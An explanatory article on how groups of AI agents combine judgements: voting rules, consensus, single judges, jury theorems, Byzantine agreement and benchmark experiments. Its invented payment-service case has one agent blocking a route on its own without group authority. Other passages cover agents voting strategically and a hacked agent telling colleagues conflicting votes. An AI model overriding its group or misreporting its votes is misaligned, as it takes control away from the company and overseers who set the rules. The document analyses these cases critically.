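# How groups of AI agents decide together, and who may act without them in an emergency

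## Groups of AI agents, decision rules and emergency overrides

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal. A language model alone only turns text into more text, but *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a system that also plans its steps, can use tools and keeps a memory from one interaction to the next. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) declined to choose among the various definitions in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Their catalogue of 30 widely used products includes only systems that work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal through several steps, cope with loosely worded instructions and can change things outside the conversation. This last ability means that an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only when a person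 follows it. An agent with access to a payment system, for example, can stop the payments itself.

Developers often put several agents on one task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives the usual reasons: agents can split a big task, try different approaches at the same time and check each other's work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which several agents, running the company's Claude model, research a complex topic together.

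Adding agents does not always improve performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that performance on a fixed set of programming problems rose steadily with team size, reaching 89% with five agents, but that coordination overhead and errors passed between agents outweighed the benefits on tasks requiring long interaction with an environment. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises, peaks and then declines as agents are added, while the amount of text to process grows with the square of their number. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) summarises a comparison of 260 set-ups in which using a team helped when the single agent was weak but hurt when it was strong, with the change occurring at a single-agent accuracy of about 45%.

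A team of AI agents needs a decision rule to turn its members' answers into one action. The choice of rule can change that action even when the members' answers stay the same.

### Seven agents and one payment route

Suppose that seven agents run a payment service. The case is invented but plausible. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from many countries, lists an Agent Payments Protocol among the emerging standards for interaction between different organisations' agents. Traffic on one payment route starts to look like an attack, but it might be an ordinary rush of customers. The agents can block the route (A), slow it down (B) or leave it open (C). Three agents rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A.

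Under a plurality vote, the option with the most first choices wins, even if it has less than half of them. A has three first choices and B and C have two each, so A wins and the service blocks the route. But four of the seven agents rank blocking last, and A would lose a head-to-head vote against either B or C by four to three. These lower rankings don't affect the result because plurality counts only first choices.

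Ranked voting takes into account the lower choices on each ballot. The best-known version is the Borda count. As Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) define it in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, the option in place *i* on a ballot of *m* options earns *m* − *i* points. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

| Agents | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
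|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Now the service slows the route. Instant-runoff voting, another ranked method, repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and hands its votes to the next option on those ballots. Here B and C tie for elimination, which is awkward. If B goes, its two votes pass to C, which beats A by four to three; if C goes, B beats A by the same score. So the seven unchanged ballots can produce A, B or C, depending on the rule and on how it breaks a tie. (The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of counting rankings meets every one of a short list of reasonable demands.)

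Approval voting lets each agent vote for as many options as it likes, and the option with the most votes wins. The outcome depends on how many options each agent approves as well as how it ranks them. If every agent approves its top two, B gets seven votes, C four and A three. If every agent approves all three options, they tie at seven. Kaesberg and colleagues tested approval voting with a small open model, and it ended without an agreed answer in 59% of cases, often because the agents voted for every option. They also tested cumulative voting, where each agent divides up to 25 points among the options and can show how strongly it favours one.

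A supermajority rule requires a stated share of the votes above one half. With a 60% rule on first choices, an option needs five of the seven agents, since four make only 57%. A has three, so the vote produces no decision. Payments continue in the meantime, and the route stays open because it was open when the vote began. In practice the group gets C, the first choice of two agents. A high threshold guards against rash changes, which is sensible where doing nothing is safe but much less so where doing nothing loses money.

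The group could instead debate, with agents reading each other's answers over several rounds and possibly revising their own. Consensus is agreement reached through such discussion by all members, or by a stated large share of them. Researchers use the word loosely. Kaesberg and colleagues speak of "majority consensus" when more than half agree, while Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, reserves the term for cases where nobody disagrees or, ideally, everyone explicitly agrees. B looks like the natural compromise for the payment agents because none of them ranks it last, but they may never agree on it. Tillmann points out that consensus-seeking can stall, and almost every system in his review stops the discussion after a fixed number of rounds.

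A judge, one agent that reads the others' answers and decides alone, ends the discussion sooner. In their survey of 52 systems, Zhao and colleagues found that most relied on either a single deciding agent or plurality, and that the single decider was more popular. Developers call this agent a leader, a critic, a teacher or a commander. *AgentCDM*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, defines the arrangement formally. Each of *n* agents receives a question *s* and independently produces an answer, giving *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₙ. The deciding agent receives {*s*, *a*₁, … *a*ₙ} and produces the final answer, which need not depend on how many agents supported it. A judge could leave the route open because one agent had noticed that a large shop was holding a sale. It could also be persuaded by a bad argument, or favour whichever answer it read first, and no later step would correct the mistake.

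Polling without discussion is the other extreme. Each agent answers without seeing the others' answers, and a program counts or averages the results, using any of the counting methods above. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of agents on legal questions, notes that voting keeps the lines of reasoning separate until the last step, whereas consensus requires agents to negotiate towards a shared conclusion. Separation prevents one agent's mistake from spreading to the others, but it doesn't prevent shared errors, which several agents make because they have similar training, inputs or prompts. Nearly all the products in the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues are built on just three families of models, so a poll of seven agents may produce fewer than seven independent answers.

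### When one agent acts first

In the earlier example of the 60% rule, if the attack drains $5,000 a minute and each round of discussion takes four minutes, the service will have lost $60,000 after three rounds without a decision. If one of the three agents that favour A then blocks the route on its own, it stops the losses but also stops payments from every honest customer using the route.

This is an emergency override, an urgent action taken without the group's ordinary decision procedure or against its result. In the example, no option had reached 60%, so there was no decision for the agent to go against. If the group had already chosen B by a Borda count, the same block would have gone against a decision, which seems more serious even though the effect on the payments is identical.

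Much of the vocabulary for overrides comes from people who run blockchains, shared ledgers that many independent computers maintain. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for one such system, notes that many others rely on pauses, freezes and emergency councils that operate outside normal governance. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, sort these mechanisms by who may start them and how much they affect.

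Trigger authority is the right of a person, agent or body to start an override. In Elem and Talmon's scheme for blockchains, it may belong to a fixed set of people with cryptographic keys, a council with limited delegated powers, or the whole membership, acting by formal vote. The payment service could likewise give it to one agent, a panel of three, or all seven. If the lone agent could block the route only because a developer forgot to remove a permission, it was able to act but had no trigger authority.

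An override's scope is how much of a system it stops or changes. Elem and Talmon list five levels, from broadest to narrowest: an entire network, one asset, one application, one feature and particular accounts. For the payment service, a broad override would halt all payments, the agent's block halts one route, and a narrower override would freeze only the few accounts behind the suspicious traffic. Narrower overrides spare more bystanders but need better evidence about which accounts to freeze, and that evidence may not exist yet during an attack. Duration also matters, because a month-long block on one route can do more damage than a full stop that lasts a minute. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* asks how to make emergency powers time-bounded and revocable as well as limited in scope.

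Ratification is a later decision, by the ordinary procedure, to approve or reverse the override. Something close to it happened on the blockchain Sui in May 2025, after a thief took $220 million from an exchange called Cetus. The operators who confirm Sui's transactions froze $162 million by refusing to process anything from two of the thief's addresses. In a later vote weighted by financial stake, 90.9% of the stake backed a plan to recover the money. Elem and Talmon treat this as a hybrid case, in which the freeze came first and the vote supplied a mandate for what to do with the frozen funds. The voters therefore authorised the next step more than they approved the freeze. They were mainly people and organisations, not AI agents, as were the operators.

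The outcome of a ratification vote among the seven payment agents depends on which option needs 60%. Suppose their rankings haven't changed, so three prefer to keep the block and four prefer to reopen the route. If keeping the block requires 60%, the block is lifted. If lifting it requires 60%, four votes out of seven aren't enough, and the block stays in place against the wishes of a majority. In that second case, the agent that acted alone has not only closed the route but also shifted the burden of finding five votes onto its opponents, because the 60% rule that used to protect the open route now protects the block. A rule that makes every override lapse unless the group approves it would shift the burden back.

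A decision is legitimate if those subject to it have good reason to accept it as rightly made. Perceived legitimacy is whether they do accept it, which in Elem and Talmon's account depends on the outcome as well as on scope, authority and procedural safeguards. The two can differ, since customers might approve of an agent blocking something it had no right to block, simply because their money was safe in the morning.

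### Being right and being binding

Suppose the records later show that the attack was real and that slowing the route would not have stopped it. The lone agent was right, and four of its colleagues had ranked the right option last, but that doesn't show the agent was entitled to act. Suppose instead that the group had voted for C under its proper rules and the attack had then succeeded. The decision would have been wrong, but an agent on the losing side may still have been bound at the time to leave the route open. Theories of authority disagree about when and why a group's decision binds a dissenter.

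So whether a group decision is likely to be correct is a separate question from whether it binds anyone. A poll that only advises a human operator, for example, can be highly accurate and bind nobody. Whether a decision is binding may also differ for each party it affects. The other six agents voted, and the company that owns the service set the rules. The customers whose payments stopped did neither, and a flawless count among seven agents gives them no obvious reason to accept the result.

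It can also be hard to say which decision is correct. The agents might disagree about whether an attack is under way, which the records may settle later. Or they might agree on the odds of an attack but disagree about how bad it is to hold up honest payments, in which case there may be no record to consult. Most experiments on decision rules avoid this problem by using test questions with known answers. Tillmann observes that outside that setting it is much harder to say which rule is better, because there is no universally accepted measure. If one rule beats another by a few percentage points on such a test, that is evidence that it is more accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone should obey it.

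The evidence on whether groups decide correctly consists of mathematical theorems, which hold as far as their assumptions do, and many experiments in which AI agents vote, debate or defer to a judge, mostly on test questions and in simulations. The arguments about emergency action come largely from philosophy and constitutional law, and the measurements come from blockchains. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents, found that emergency mechanisms came into play in 130 of them, and could verify the timing and outcome of an intervention in only 52. There is little direct evidence on AI agents in real emergencies, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that where several agents interact, investigators may struggle to identify when and how things went wrong. Findings about people may not fully apply to AI agents. A human council loses time because its members are asleep or in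 different time zones, while seven agents might be able to vote within seconds. If they can, the case for letting one of them act alone is weaker than the human record would suggest.

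## What mathematics says about combining judgements

If seven agents can vote within seconds, it matters how much better their vote is than one agent's answer. The oldest mathematical result on this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It deals with a choice between two options, one of which is correct regardless of how the group votes. The payment agents, for example, might have to decide whether the traffic on the route is an attack or an ordinary rush of customers.

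The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out Condorcet's two assumptions. Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the probability that another is. If both assumptions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the formula for *n* voters, where *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 is the smallest majority:

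P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *h*) · *p*ʰ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from *h* = *m* to *h* = *n*

Here C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick *h* voters out of *n*, and each term is the probability that exactly *h* voters are right. For seven independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, the terms are:

| Agents that are right | Ways to pick them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 22.7% |
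| 5 | 21 | 31.8% |
| 6 | 7 | 24.7% |
| 7 | 1 | 8.2% |
| Any majority | | 87.4% |

If seven agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 87.4% of the time. Three such agents would reach 78.4% and fifteen would reach 95%. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, the theorem implies that a majority of seven is right 29% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

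With more than two options, a group can choose correctly even if each agent is right less than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes List and Goodin's extension to plurality voting, which requires only that each independent voter be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. If each agent in a very large group picked the right response 40% of the time and each of two wrong ones 30% of the time, the plurality vote would almost certainly be right.

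### When agents make the same mistake

Independence is the assumption that AI agents are most likely to break. If the seven agents work independently, as before, on half of all occasions and all copy one shared signal on the other half, their vote is only as accurate as the signal when they copy. With a signal that is right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 87.4%, or about 78.7%, almost the same as that of three independent agents. Adding agents helps only on the independent occasions, so even if the group were always right on those, its accuracy could not exceed 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85%.

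Copying also makes a unanimous vote less reliable. If attacks and ordinary rushes are equally common, seven independent agents that all agree are right more than 99.7% of the time. In the copying example, seven agents that all agree are right only about 72% of the time, because most unanimous votes come from the shared signal. A six-to-one vote is right 98.6% of the time, since one dissenter is enough to show that the agents weren't copying. Real agents won't divide their time so neatly between copying and judging independently, but the example is a good reason to be suspicious of unanimity among agents built on one model. Shapley and Grofman describe a case with three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, and the best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority but do the opposite of a unanimous vote.

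Shared errors can arise even when agents copy nothing and never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls anything that influences two or more votes, such as a witness report, a common cause, and notes that common causes usually make voters right together as well as wrong together. (How strongly agents' errors are linked in practice is a matter for experiments, which come later.)

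*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts Condorcet's model to jurors who share evidence. The facts of the case influence the evidence, which in turn influences the votes, rather than influencing each vote directly as in Condorcet's model. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, but even an ideal observer can be wrong if the evidence is misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Dietrich and List proved that, as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

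Suppose all seven payment agents read the same log, which points to the right conclusion in five incidents out of six, and each agent interprets it correctly 80% of the time. A single agent is then right 70% of the time, as before. Voting corrects most misreadings of the log but not errors in the log itself, so the majority of seven is right 81.1% of the time, and adding more agents can't raise that above 83.3%. When the log is misleading, a single agent has a 20% chance of being right by misreading it, but the majority has only a 3.3% chance.

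This creates a problem for rules that require high confidence before anyone acts. If the service may block a route only when it is 95% sure of an attack, even a unanimous vote by agents reading that log cannot justify a block, however many of them there are. Dietrich and List proved a similar result for "beyond reasonable doubt" in courts. The service would do better to spend its money on a second source of evidence than on an eighth agent.

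Part of Condorcet's optimistic result can hold even when votes are dependent. Votes that are dependent overall may be independent once all their common causes are held fixed. But some values of those causes mislead everyone, and voters are then no longer right more than half the time. A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, weakens the competence assumption. It allows voters to do worse than a coin toss in some circumstances, provided that they beat it by any given margin at least as often as they fall short by the same margin. Larger groups are then still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. The payment agents reading the log meet this weaker assumption because they are 80% accurate in five incidents out of six and 20% accurate in the other.

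Debate makes agents more alike, but it can also make each of them more accurate by spreading information that only one of them had. The group's accuracy can therefore rise or fall. If debate raises every agent's accuracy from 70% to 80% but leaves them always agreeing, the group is right 80% of the time. That is worse than the 87.4% of seven independent agents voting without debate, and slightly better than the 78.7% of agents that copy half the time. The theorems don't show which case is closer to reality.

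### Giving better agents more weight

Condorcet also assumed that all voters are equally good. If they aren't, adding a weak member can make the majority less accurate. Shapley and Grofman consider five independent voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the stronger voters alone. The best rule follows the two strong voters when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't, which gives 92.7%.

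The general solution is a weighted vote. If the voters are independent and the two options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the most accurate rule gives a voter with accuracy *p* the weight

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and chooses the option with the larger total weight. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds that the voter is right. Independent odds multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why adding up weights works. (Shapley and Grofman print base-10 logarithms labelled as natural ones, but any base picks the same winner.) An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts in favour of the other option.

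By this formula, one agent with 90% accuracy outweighs five with 60%. The strong agent's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, while each of the others has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41, for a total of 2.03. When the strong agent disagrees with all five, the odds are 9 to 7.6 that it is right. If there were a sixth agent with 60% accuracy and all six disagreed with the strong agent, they would be more likely to be right. With five, the best rule is to always follow the strong agent, which is right 90% of the time. Giving each agent one vote and settling ties with a coin toss would be right about 77% of the time.

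That is a strong argument for leaving decisions to the best agent only if we know which agent is best and how accurate it is. Berend and Sapir warn in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* that the assumption of full knowledge about members' competence is often far from true. In this example, the strong agent outweighs the other five only if its accuracy is above 88.4%. If it has been right in 90 of its last 100 decisions, its true accuracy could easily be 85%, in which case the group should follow the other five when they all disagree with it. A record on test questions may be an even worse guide, because an emergency probably won't resemble the test.

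The weights also assume independence, and an agent shouldn't gain influence just because someone has copied it. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose judgements are linked into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then treating each bloc as one voter. Suppose five of the seven payment agents run on one model and always agree, the other two each run on a model of their own, and each model is independently right 70% of the time. If every agent has a vote, the bloc of five always wins and the group is right 70% of the time. Giving each model one vote instead discards four votes and raises the group's accuracy to 78.4%.

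The same theory gives one reason to use a supermajority rule. Shapley and Grofman point out that if one option is more likely to be correct before anyone votes, or if wrongly choosing it would do less harm, the other option should need more than half of the total weight. The right threshold then depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so it need not be the same for every decision.

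### When the reasons and the decision conflict

So far the group has faced a single question. In practice a decision usually rests on several, and a group of perfectly logical agents can give answers that don't fit together. Three agents agree that they should block the route if, and only if, the traffic is an attack and blocking would stop it. They judge the matter as follows:

| | Is it an attack? | Would blocking stop it? | Block the route? |
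|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for blocking the route and a majority also votes against blocking it. The group therefore blocks the route if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but leaves it open if it votes only on the conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) traces this problem, called the discursive dilemma, to legal scholars who noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges. The paper also describes a case in which a majority of three employees accepts each of three premises for giving up a pay rise, yet all three reject the conclusion.

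List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers a group of two or more members who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial. The members' own judgements must be complete (each member accepts every proposition or its denial), consistent (nobody accepts both) and deductively closed (a member who accepts P and Q separately also accepts "P and Q"). No procedure can guarantee group judgements with the same three properties while also meeting these conditions:

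- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of such judgements.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the members around makes no difference to the result.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A group can avoid the impossibility result by relaxing one of its conditions. Letting one judge decide alone breaks anonymity, and voting only on the premises breaks systematicity. Discussion may help without breaking either, if it brings the members' judgements close enough together. For example, suppose an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. The majority's judgements will then match those of the member in the middle, which are consistent. The group can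 also decline to judge some of the propositions. List and Pettit don't think it feasible to give up consistency or deductive closure, and an operator reading the log of an emergency would presumably want both.

A procedure can produce consistent judgements and still reach the wrong decision, so accuracy needs a separate comparison. The figures here assume that the three agents judge each premise independently with 70% accuracy. When both premises are true, an agent reaches the right conclusion only if it judges both correctly, which happens 49% of the time. A majority vote on the conclusion is then right 48.5% of the time and gets worse as agents are added, because 49% is below half. Voting on the premises is right 61.5% of the time and improves with more agents. However, it also causes more mistaken blocks. When only one premise is true, voting on the premises blocks the route 16.9% of the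 time, compared with 11.4% for voting on the conclusion. These figures would change if the agents were better at judging the conclusion directly than at judging the premises.

### When the agents want different things

Arrow's theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with ranked voting, applies to a finite group of at least two voters with at least three options. The rule must turn the voters' rankings into a group ranking that compares every pair of options and never runs in a circle. Arrow proved that no such rule meets all of the following conditions:

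- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Pareto:** if every voter ranks X above Y, the group does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ordering of X and Y depends only on how the voters order X and Y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no voter's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.

Majority votes between pairs of options fail because they can form a cycle. If three agents rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Borda count always gives a ranking but breaks the third condition. In the earlier count for the payment service, A and C tied on 6 points each. If the three agents that ranked the options A-B-C switch to A-C-B, C rises to 9 points and A stays on 6. C is now ahead of A, although no agent has changed which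 of the two it prefers.

Arrow's theorem does not rule out an optimal way of combining AI agents' answers to a problem. Tillmann infers that it does by treating the answers as preferences, but Arrow's conditions describe how a rule should respond to voters' rankings and do not involve a correct answer. A simple majority vote between two options also meets all of these conditions. When a problem has a correct answer, a rule can be optimal in the sense that it is right as often as possible. For independent voters choosing between two options, the weighted vote above is optimal in this sense. With more options, the most accurate rule is to pick the answer that is most probable given all the votes. Finding that answer may be hard, since it requires knowing how the agents' errors are distributed.

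The theorem does matter when agents represent people who want different things. The agents might be dividing a computing budget among several departments, or arranging a meeting for people with different priorities. Many tasks mix questions of fact with conflicting preferences, and a single vote on A, B or C doesn't separate the two. The payment service could instead let the agents estimate the probability of an attack and leave the company to decide how much disruption to honest customers is acceptable.

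Agents with conflicting preferences also have a reason to misreport them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to deterministic rules that choose one winner from three or more options (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026, *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*). If every option can win under some set of ballots and no voter is a dictator, then in at least one situation a voter can get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking. The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options.

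The payment service's plurality vote is such a situation if ties go to the less drastic option. When everyone votes sincerely, A wins with three votes, while B and C get two each. But suppose one of the agents that rank the options C, B, A votes for B instead of C. A and B then tie with three votes each, and B wins, which that agent prefers to A. The theorem doesn't imply that such opportunities are common or that AI agents will spot them. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test of whether language models do, but their paper reports only calculated baselines.

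Even agents that all want the correct answer may have a reason to vote against their own judgement. Suppose seven agents must either block the route or leave it open, and blocking it takes five votes. Both mistakes are equally bad, and attacks and ordinary rushes are equally common. An agent that sees no attack can reason that its vote matters only if exactly four of the other six vote to block. In that case four agents have seen an attack and three, including itself, haven't, so an attack is more likely than not and it should vote to block. If every agent reasons this way, they block the route whatever they have seen. With a simple majority, a vote matters only when the other six are split three to three, so each agent does best to vote as it sees things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers have found more generally that a carefully chosen voting rule can make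 honest voting rational.

### Agreement when some agents are faulty

All of this assumes that the agents at least count the same votes. A hacked agent could tell three colleagues that it votes to block the route and tell the other three that it votes to leave it open. The two groups would then reach different totals and might act on different results. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it can misbehave in any way at all, including by telling different colleagues different things. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, if members have no signatures that others cannot forge, *n* members can guarantee agreement despite *f* Byzantine ones only if

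*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Four agents can tolerate one Byzantine member, and seven can tolerate two. Unforgeable signatures let a group tolerate more if messages arrive within a known time. If messages may be late by an unknown amount, these limits hold even with signatures.

When messages can be late, the group has to be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f* members, since *f* may never reply. Any two sets of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. At least one of these shared members must be honest to prevent two contradictory decisions, because an honest member won't support both. Since up to *f* of them may be faulty, *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. With seven agents, two of them faulty, five supporters are enough for a decision, and any two sets of five share at least three agents, at least one of which is honest.

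The protocol guarantees that all honest members end up with the same answer and that, if they all started with the same answer, they keep it. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. If the honest payment agents have all read a forged log and concluded that there is an attack, the protocol requires them to agree that there is one. The bound also doesn't protect the group against ordinary mistakes. If every wrong answer counted as a fault, seven independent agents that are each right 70% of the time would exceed the limit of two faults in about 35% of decisions.

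The designers also have to choose *f* in advance, so they must estimate how many members could fail at once. They can reasonably do this for seven computers run by seven different companies, but it is much harder for seven agents built on one model, because a malicious instruction that works on one of them may well work on them all.

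## Experiments comparing voting, consensus and a single judge

The theorems don't establish whether agents gain more by discussing a problem than they lose by becoming more alike. Experiments can measure this, at least on test questions. In the most direct comparison of decision rules, Kaesberg and colleagues gave groups of agents the same questions and style of discussion, and changed only the rule.

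### Seven rules on the same questions

Each group had three agents running on the same language model, which first invented an expert role for each of them. For a question about a concert hall, the roles were a music connoisseur, a choir conductor and a music journalist. The agents then spoke in turn. Each could see messages from up to two rounds back, and could improve the current solution or propose a different one.

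Under the three consensus rules, each agent also stated whether it agreed with the previous message. The discussion ended once more than 50% of the agents agreed under majority consensus, more than 66% under supermajority consensus, or all of them under unanimity. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds, each wrote a final solution, and everyone voted on the solutions by plurality, ranking, cumulative points or approval. After a tie, they talked for another round and voted again. If there was still no winner after the fifth round, the program used the first agent's solution.

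Three of the six test sets mainly require knowledge: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; MMLU-Pro, its harder successor; and GPQA, which contains expert-level science questions. The other three mainly require reasoning. StrategyQA questions take several steps to answer, MuSR consists of murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 questions require finding a fact in a passage that may not contain it. Kaesberg and colleagues ran a sample of 152 to 375 questions from each set three times. Every question has a recorded answer, so the scores measure accuracy and can't show which method is better for decisions that have no answer key.

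With Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on the reasoning sets but trailed it by 2.8 points on the knowledge sets. The results differed with the larger Llama 3 70B. The table shows which family of rules was ahead and by how many points, leaving out approval voting because it often failed to produce a decision.

| Test set | Mainly requires | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
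|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | Voting by 13.1 | Voting by 13.5 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | Voting by 0.2 | Voting by 1.0 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | Voting by 26.4 | Consensus by 1.3 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | Consensus by 2.3 | Voting by 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | Consensus by 4.9 | Consensus by 2.6 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | Consensus by 1.3 | Consensus by 0.6 |
| Average | Reasoning | Voting by 13.2 | Voting by 4.4 |
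| Average | Knowledge | Consensus by 2.8 | Consensus by 0.7 |

Two-thirds of voting's large lead on reasoning came from the murder mysteries. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Kaesberg (2024) notes that the small model had trouble following the instructions for that set when it worked alone or under consensus. The lead disappeared with the larger model, which followed the instructions.

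SQuAD 2.0 is the only dataset on which voting had a big lead with both models. With the small model, voting did better when the passage contained the answer, while consensus, especially unanimity, did better when it didn't. Kaesberg argues that an unanswerable question leads one agent to propose a plausible wrong answer, which the others then vote for, whereas consensus requires several agents in a row to accept it. Voting came out ahead overall because most of the sampled questions had answers. The better rule therefore depends on how often the right response is "there isn't enough information". That may be often when a payment service is investigating a strange burst of traffic.

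The smaller differences may be partly chance. Majority and supermajority consensus both required two of the three agents to agree, since two out of three is 66.7%, but the small model's StrategyQA scores under the two rules were 59.9% and 56.4%. Discussion length also differed. Voting groups had to complete three rounds before they could vote, and they averaged 3.38 rounds, compared with 1.42 for consensus groups. If long discussions lower accuracy, some of consensus's lead on knowledge questions may come from stopping early.

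Approval voting often ended undecided because the agents approved too many answers. On MMLU it produced a winner at the first attempt in only 27% of cases, compared with 99% for simple voting. The larger model didn't fix this. It scored 50.2% on MMLU with approval voting and between 72.5% and 75.5% with the other voting rules. These agents had no interests at stake, so they lost nothing by approving a rival's answer. Agents competing for shares of a budget might approve only their own option, which would cause fewer ties from excess approvals but bring back the tactical voting that the theorems predict.

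### More agents, fewer rounds

Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the number of agents and the number of discussion rounds, each from one to ten, using simple voting on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose slightly as they added agents and fell slightly as they added rounds before the vote. Both trends were noisy, and accuracy jumped at the tenth round. *L-MAD* reports trends in the same directions for two to five agents and one to five rounds, using a newer small model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no questions about Japanese law.

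The comparison between voting and consensus has not held up as well. *L-MAD* tested four models in a set-up close to the original. Consensus led by 3.7 and 3.4 points on the two models with at least 30 billion parameters, and voting led by 2.1 and 4.0 points on the two with 8 billion. The paper's explanation is that larger models can criticise each other's arguments constructively, while smaller ones give in too easily. But the test had only 264 questions, so a lead of 3.7 points amounts to about ten questions. And on two of the four models, one of them large, a simple vote over three answers from a single agent beat both kinds of group. It is too early to choose a decision rule by the type of task or the size of the model.

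Discussion may do little good partly because agents tend to polish the first speaker's answer and rarely offer their own. Kaesberg and colleagues tried two remedies. In All-Agents Drafting, every agent writes a solution before it sees anyone else's, and the discussion then proceeds as usual. Collective Improvement also starts with independent drafts but removes the conversation. In each later round, every agent sees only the previous round's solutions and revises its own. Collective Improvement works with voting but not with consensus, which requires agents to speak in turn so that each can agree or disagree with the one before.

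On StrategyQA, Collective Improvement raised average accuracy by 7.4 points, from 58.3% to 65.7%. The paper's averages for All-Agents Drafting show a rise from 58.3% to 62.8%. That is a gain of 4.5 points, as the thesis reports, but the paper gives it as 3.3. Both methods also made the agents' final answers less similar in meaning. Telling agents to be more critical of each other reduced the similarity as much as Collective Improvement did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Variety seems to help more when it comes from independent work than from instructions to disagree.

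### Leaving the answer to a judge

Kaesberg's thesis adds a judge to the seven rules, using the same software framework, MALLM. The agents talk for three rounds and write their final solutions, as they would before a vote. The judge, a new agent with no expert role, then reads the solutions and writes the answer, which may combine several of them or differ from them all. The thesis also adds a seventh test set, made up of hard mathematics problems.

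With the larger model, the judge averaged 57.9% across the seven sets, while voting and consensus both averaged 56.4%. A single agent that reasoned step by step before answering scored higher than all three, at 60.3%. The judge scored highest of any method on StrategyQA, at 82.9%, but trailed on GPQA. On the mathematics problems, voting scored 12.0%, the judge 19.2%, consensus 23.2% and the single agent 26.7%. Kaesberg also tried giving voters and judges more information, including the full discussion, extracts from Wikipedia and scores for each agent's confidence. None of these made a clear difference.

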